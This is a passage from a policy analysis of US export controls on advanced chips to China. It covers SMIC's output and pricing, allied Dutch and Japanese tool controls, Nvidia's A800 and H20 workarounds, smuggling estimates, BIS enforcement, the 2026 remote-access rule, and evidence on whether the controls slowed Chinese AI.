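China's chip exports also rose 111% in the first ten months of 2026, to $341 billion, according to another Global Times report, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). That figure is weaker evidence for Shih's view than it looks, because it measures value, which rises with prices even if the number of chips stays the same, and because it includes advanced memory chips as well as simple ones.

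Prices in 2026 did not follow his forecast. In August, James (2026) reported in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC had raised its prices during a shortage and told customers to expect "fairer pricing". By the third quarter its revenue per wafer was about 11% higher than a year earlier, though some of the increase came from a shift towards more expensive products. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, said the industry expected a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until at least mid-2028.

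The main reason was the AI boom. AI equipment needs many chips besides its main processors, including memory, controllers and power-management chips, and factories like SMIC's can make many of these with older technology. Demand was much weaker for phones and cheaper consumer products. In *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评*, Everbright Securities analysts 付 and 王 (2026) saw no basis for raising prices there. This part of the market is closest to what Shih had in mind, and a glut could still push its prices down, particularly if AI demand weakens while China's new factories are still opening.

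There is little evidence so far that Western buyers depend on SMIC. Customers in China provided 90.8% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and customers in the United States only 7.8%. These percentages understate its reach abroad, since a chip sold to a Chinese manufacturer may leave the country inside a car or a washing machine. Western buyers may also depend on other Chinese chipmakers, whose sales are not in SMIC's accounts.

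The US government responded to the risk by doubling its tariff on Chinese semiconductors to 50% at the start of 2025. In December of that year, after an investigation into China's older chips, it announced an additional tariff but set the rate at zero until June 2027. The delay suggests that officials saw the danger as more future than immediate, or that they did not want to upset trade relations with China at the time.

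It is hard to say how much of the expansion the controls caused. China had made a domestic chip industry a national priority and spent tens of billions of dollars on it before October 2022, so it would have built many of these factories anyway. The controls gave it more reason to build them by showing Chinese companies that foreign supplies could be cut off, and by leaving older chips as the area in which Chinese factories could still buy foreign tools fairly freely. Tom's Hardware's *Applied Materials* reported in November 2022 that Chinese chipmakers might adjust their processes to stay outside the limits. Shih was probably right that the controls would push investment towards simpler chips, but state subsidies had started the expansion and the AI boom has so far absorbed much of the output.

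## The doubts about enforcement and allied support, and what followed

The 7 October report included three warnings about the rule's effectiveness. A senior official told Nakashima and colleagues anonymously that controls by the US alone "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". William Reinsch, a senior Commerce official under President Clinton, said the effort "won't work unless the affected governments and companies are willing to cooperate". Michael McCaul, then the top Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, welcomed the rule but said that lax enforcement would undermine it.

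Reinsch also worried that controls could go too far and deprive American companies of the money they needed to invest in new technology. He had helped create the policy that the rule replaced, and in a CSIS column, *Export Controls*, he admitted to mixed feelings about the change. He thought the rule would reinforce China's drive to build its own technology companies, but that China had decided to build them years earlier.

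### End-use checks

BIS changed its policy on end-use checks the same day. In these checks, officials confirm that an exported item is in the place the exporter declared and is being used as declared. Officials need the host government's cooperation to do this, and some governments had been delaying or blocking visits.

The new policy set two deadlines, according to *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). If a government prevented a check on a company for 60 days after BIS asked for it, BIS would start adding the company to the Unverified List. If the check had still not happened 60 days after that, BIS would start moving the company to the Entity List.

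The Unverified List slows trade because the buyer must sign a statement before each shipment and the seller loses exemptions from licensing. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* pointed out that BIS could now add a company to the Entity List because of something the company's government did. This probably helped BIS, since it gave Chinese companies a reason to press Beijing to allow the visits.

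The policy had quick results. On 15 December 2022, BIS took 25 Chinese parties off its lists after successful checks, according to its *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022). It moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List because Russia was still preventing checks. It also moved the memory-chip maker YMTC from the Unverified List to the Entity List that day, but for reasons unrelated to a check.

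End-use checks are less useful against chip smuggling. They can confirm that a company is genuine and has the goods on the day of the visit, but its staff can move a server afterwards. Smugglers also tend to declare a buyer outside China, so a check on that buyer would take place in another country.

Companies could reorganise faster than BIS listed them. Gregory Allen of CSIS called it "extremely telling" that BIS had not listed leading Chinese AI chip designers such as Cambricon in time for the October announcement (Export Compliance Daily, 2022). He said Chinese organisations could change shell companies in days or weeks. BIS listed 21 Chinese AI chip organisations, including Cambricon, in December.

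### Dutch, Japanese and other allied controls

The official's warning about other countries applied mainly to chipmaking tools. The foreign direct product rule already covered most advanced chips made abroad, but ASML and Tokyo Electron could still sell many of their own machines to China.

The Netherlands and Japan agreed in January 2023 to add controls. Japan's took effect on 23 July and covered 23 kinds of equipment, including machines for lithography, etching and cleaning. The Dutch controls followed on 1 September and covered ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, although ASML already had licences to ship them until the end of the year. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licensing requirement to two older models.

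The Netherlands and Japan, the two most important allied governments, had joined the US in restricting exports within a year. But Chinese factories had used that year to stock up on chipmaking tools, and Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many of those tools.

BIS also made concessions to allied companies. In 2023 it let a few foreign chipmakers send most American equipment to their factories in China without individual licences. In August 2025 it announced that it would end this arrangement, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). It said it would grant licences for what these factories needed to keep running, but not for expanding them or upgrading their technology.

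Congress is now considering more pressure on allies. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's equipment in China and give partner governments 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators softened the servicing rules, so ASML would need US permission to maintain restricted machines but would not be banned outright from doing so. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that China objected when lawmakers first moved to include the three bills in July. Congress had not passed the defence bill by 5 December 2026.

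### The A800 and the October 2023 revision

Nvidia found a legal way around the chip limits within weeks. In November 2022 it announced the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but passed data to other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. That put it below the data-transfer limit, so Nvidia could sell it freely in China. It later made a similar version of the H100, called the H800.

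The slower links delay Chinese developers less than might be expected from the drop in speed, because chips spend only part of their time exchanging data. If a training run on A100s takes 100 days, with 80 spent calculating and 20 waiting for data, links at two-thirds of the speed would increase the waiting to 30 days and the whole run to 110. Engineers can reduce the delay further by having chips calculate while data is on its way.

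CSIS concluded that BIS had relied too heavily on link speed, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable. BIS had also underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a revision that removed the link-speed test. The A800 then needed a licence because its calculating score was the same as the A100's. The revision kept the licence requirement for all of China, and BIS presented it as closing loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023). It also extended the requirement to companies with headquarters in China wherever they operated. A Chinese company's data centre in Singapore now needed a licence for these chips, which the 2022 limits had generally not required.

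The revision took effect on 17 November 2023, so Chinese companies had been able to buy A800s for about a year. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a score of about 2,400, half the new main limit. It was much weaker for training, but its plentiful fast memory made it good at running trained models. The Trump administration restricted H20 exports in April 2025, then agreed that summer to license them.

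### How many chips smugglers have moved

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) gives the most detailed public estimate of smuggling. Its median is about 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the computing power China acquired for AI training that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

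Grunewald and Fist reached these figures with a probabilistic model that extrapolated from known cases. Six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling, including a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. Sellers described using foreign shell companies and labelling shipments as tea or toys. Grunewald and Fist also found 132 advertisements for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s.

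The advertisements are weak evidence, as Grunewald and Fist acknowledged, because several resellers may advertise the same chips and some may have none. The two researchers were also inconsistent about their certainty, writing that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips although their range goes down to 10,000. Smuggling was clearly common in 2024, but the estimate does not show whether it was a small or a large part of China's supply.

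The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has a newer and much higher figure, counting more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would be about a million H100s, or fewer of the newer chips that use more power. The figure comes from one firm's data and is not limited to a single year, so it does not directly contradict the 2024 estimate.

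Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public with earlier statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion.

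Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Nvidia stopped supplying it in June 2025, after inspections of its data centres. Huang said Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to show some of the equipment during the inspections. He also said he had believed that Megaspeed was not sending chips to China.

### BIS's staff, budget and penalties

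BIS had few people to look for smugglers. According to Grunewald and Fist, it had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly only two Mandarin speakers on its own staff in May 2024. Its enforcement budget had fallen in real terms, while the Russia controls and then the chip rule had greatly increased its work. The whole bureau's annual budget was $191 million in 2025, when the White House asked Congress for $313 million. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers' profits from three reported cases were more than twice the annual budget for export enforcement.

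BIS nevertheless added a record 519 parties to the Entity List in 2022, according to its *Export Enforcement* review, and created a new officer's post in Taiwan. But most of the major cases in the review concerned Russia, and none concerned AI chips for China. This is not surprising, since the chip limits had applied for only ten weeks.

The largest recent penalties were for violating restrictions other than the October 2022 rule. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for sending chipmaking machines to a Chinese customer through South Korea without a licence. The shipments, made in 2021 and 2022, broke Entity List restrictions that had applied to the customer since 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not name the customer in its announcement, but the 2020 listing date fits SMIC.

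Two other large penalties involved companies on the Entity List. Cadence, the design software company, agreed in July 2025 to pay BIS $95 million because employees of its Chinese subsidiary had supplied organisations that developed supercomputers for China's military. The German manufacturer Bosch agreed in June 2026 to a $36 million penalty for selling Huawei sensors and software that required a licence under the Huawei version of the foreign direct product rule.

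The Justice Department has brought criminal cases over the chip limits. In December 2025 it announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, some of them to China.

Applied Materials paid twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows, but the sum was less than 4% of the company's sales in one quarter of 2022. BIS took more than three years to reach the settlement. Penalties against large companies for breaking the October 2022 rule may therefore still be coming, so their absence so far is poor evidence that companies have obeyed it.

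McCaul's concern is now common in both parties. Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are seeking records on the Singapore case, and that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled a diversion investigation involving Nvidia.

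### The rules in December 2026

The US has loosened its policy on selling some chips to China while tightening its policy on Chinese companies' use of chips elsewhere. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. Applicants must show that the sale will not reduce supply for American customers and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers. An independent laboratory in the US must also test the chips.

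This was a large change, because the H200 scores about 15,800 on the 2022 scale, more than three times the limit that had stopped sales of the A100. But few H200s may be going to China now. Faisal reported in December that Nvidia had stopped selling them under licence, though it still earned $2.4 billion from weaker chips there in its latest quarter.

In May 2026, BIS issued guidance on sales to Chinese companies' overseas units. On 16 November it announced a rule on remote access, in which a Chinese company rents computing power from a data centre in another country without taking possession of the chips. The earlier controls had mostly covered chip shipments, so renting was often legal.

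Under the new rule, Chinese companies need a licence to rent large amounts of restricted computing power abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that exporting advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Lutnick sees an unusually high risk of diversion, also requires a licence. The rule took effect on 19 November, and companies with existing arrangements have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or end them.

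BIS, which normally writes export controls, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The announcement came days after Huang had briefly resigned, partly over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI* (2026) reported that his departure had heightened concern about Chinese access to chips through data centres in Southeast Asia.

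The other two bills attached to the defence bill would put parts of this policy into law. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad, which would address the main weakness of end-use checks.

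### Whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI

China started out heavily dependent on American companies, which designed more than 90% of the AI chips in its data centres, according to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS when it wrote the rule, later said in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* that the aim was to sustain an American advantage in military AI. By that standard, the controls can succeed even if Chinese AI keeps improving, as long as they slow its progress.

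People who think the controls have worked point to the shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips, according to data that Grunewald and Fist cited. Chinese companies have also paid smugglers and rented computers in Malaysia to use American chips, which few would do if Huawei's chips were good and plentiful enough.

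Sceptics cite DeepSeek's V3, which was released in December 2024 and came close to the best American models of the time. The company reported training it on only 2,048 H800s. Sceptics argue that the controls pushed Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently and gave Huawei a protected market, while companies that needed more computing power found it abroad.

DeepSeek's V3 is better evidence against the original rule than against the later ones. The H800 was legal to buy until November 2023 because of the link-speed gap, so DeepSeek had access to chips that BIS had never meant to allow. The chip count for V3's final training run also leaves out earlier experiments and the computing power needed to serve users. A chip shortage can limit both even if the company can still train one excellent model.

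The controls have probably made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, but nobody can say with much confidence how much this has delayed their models. Smuggling, foreign data centres and changes in American policy have all weakened them, so nobody has been able to observe their full effect for long. The remote-access rule may provide a better test. SemiAnalysis has already tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI. It expects that Chinese companies may move more training back to China, where they would depend more on Huawei's chips and any Nvidia chips they can still get.
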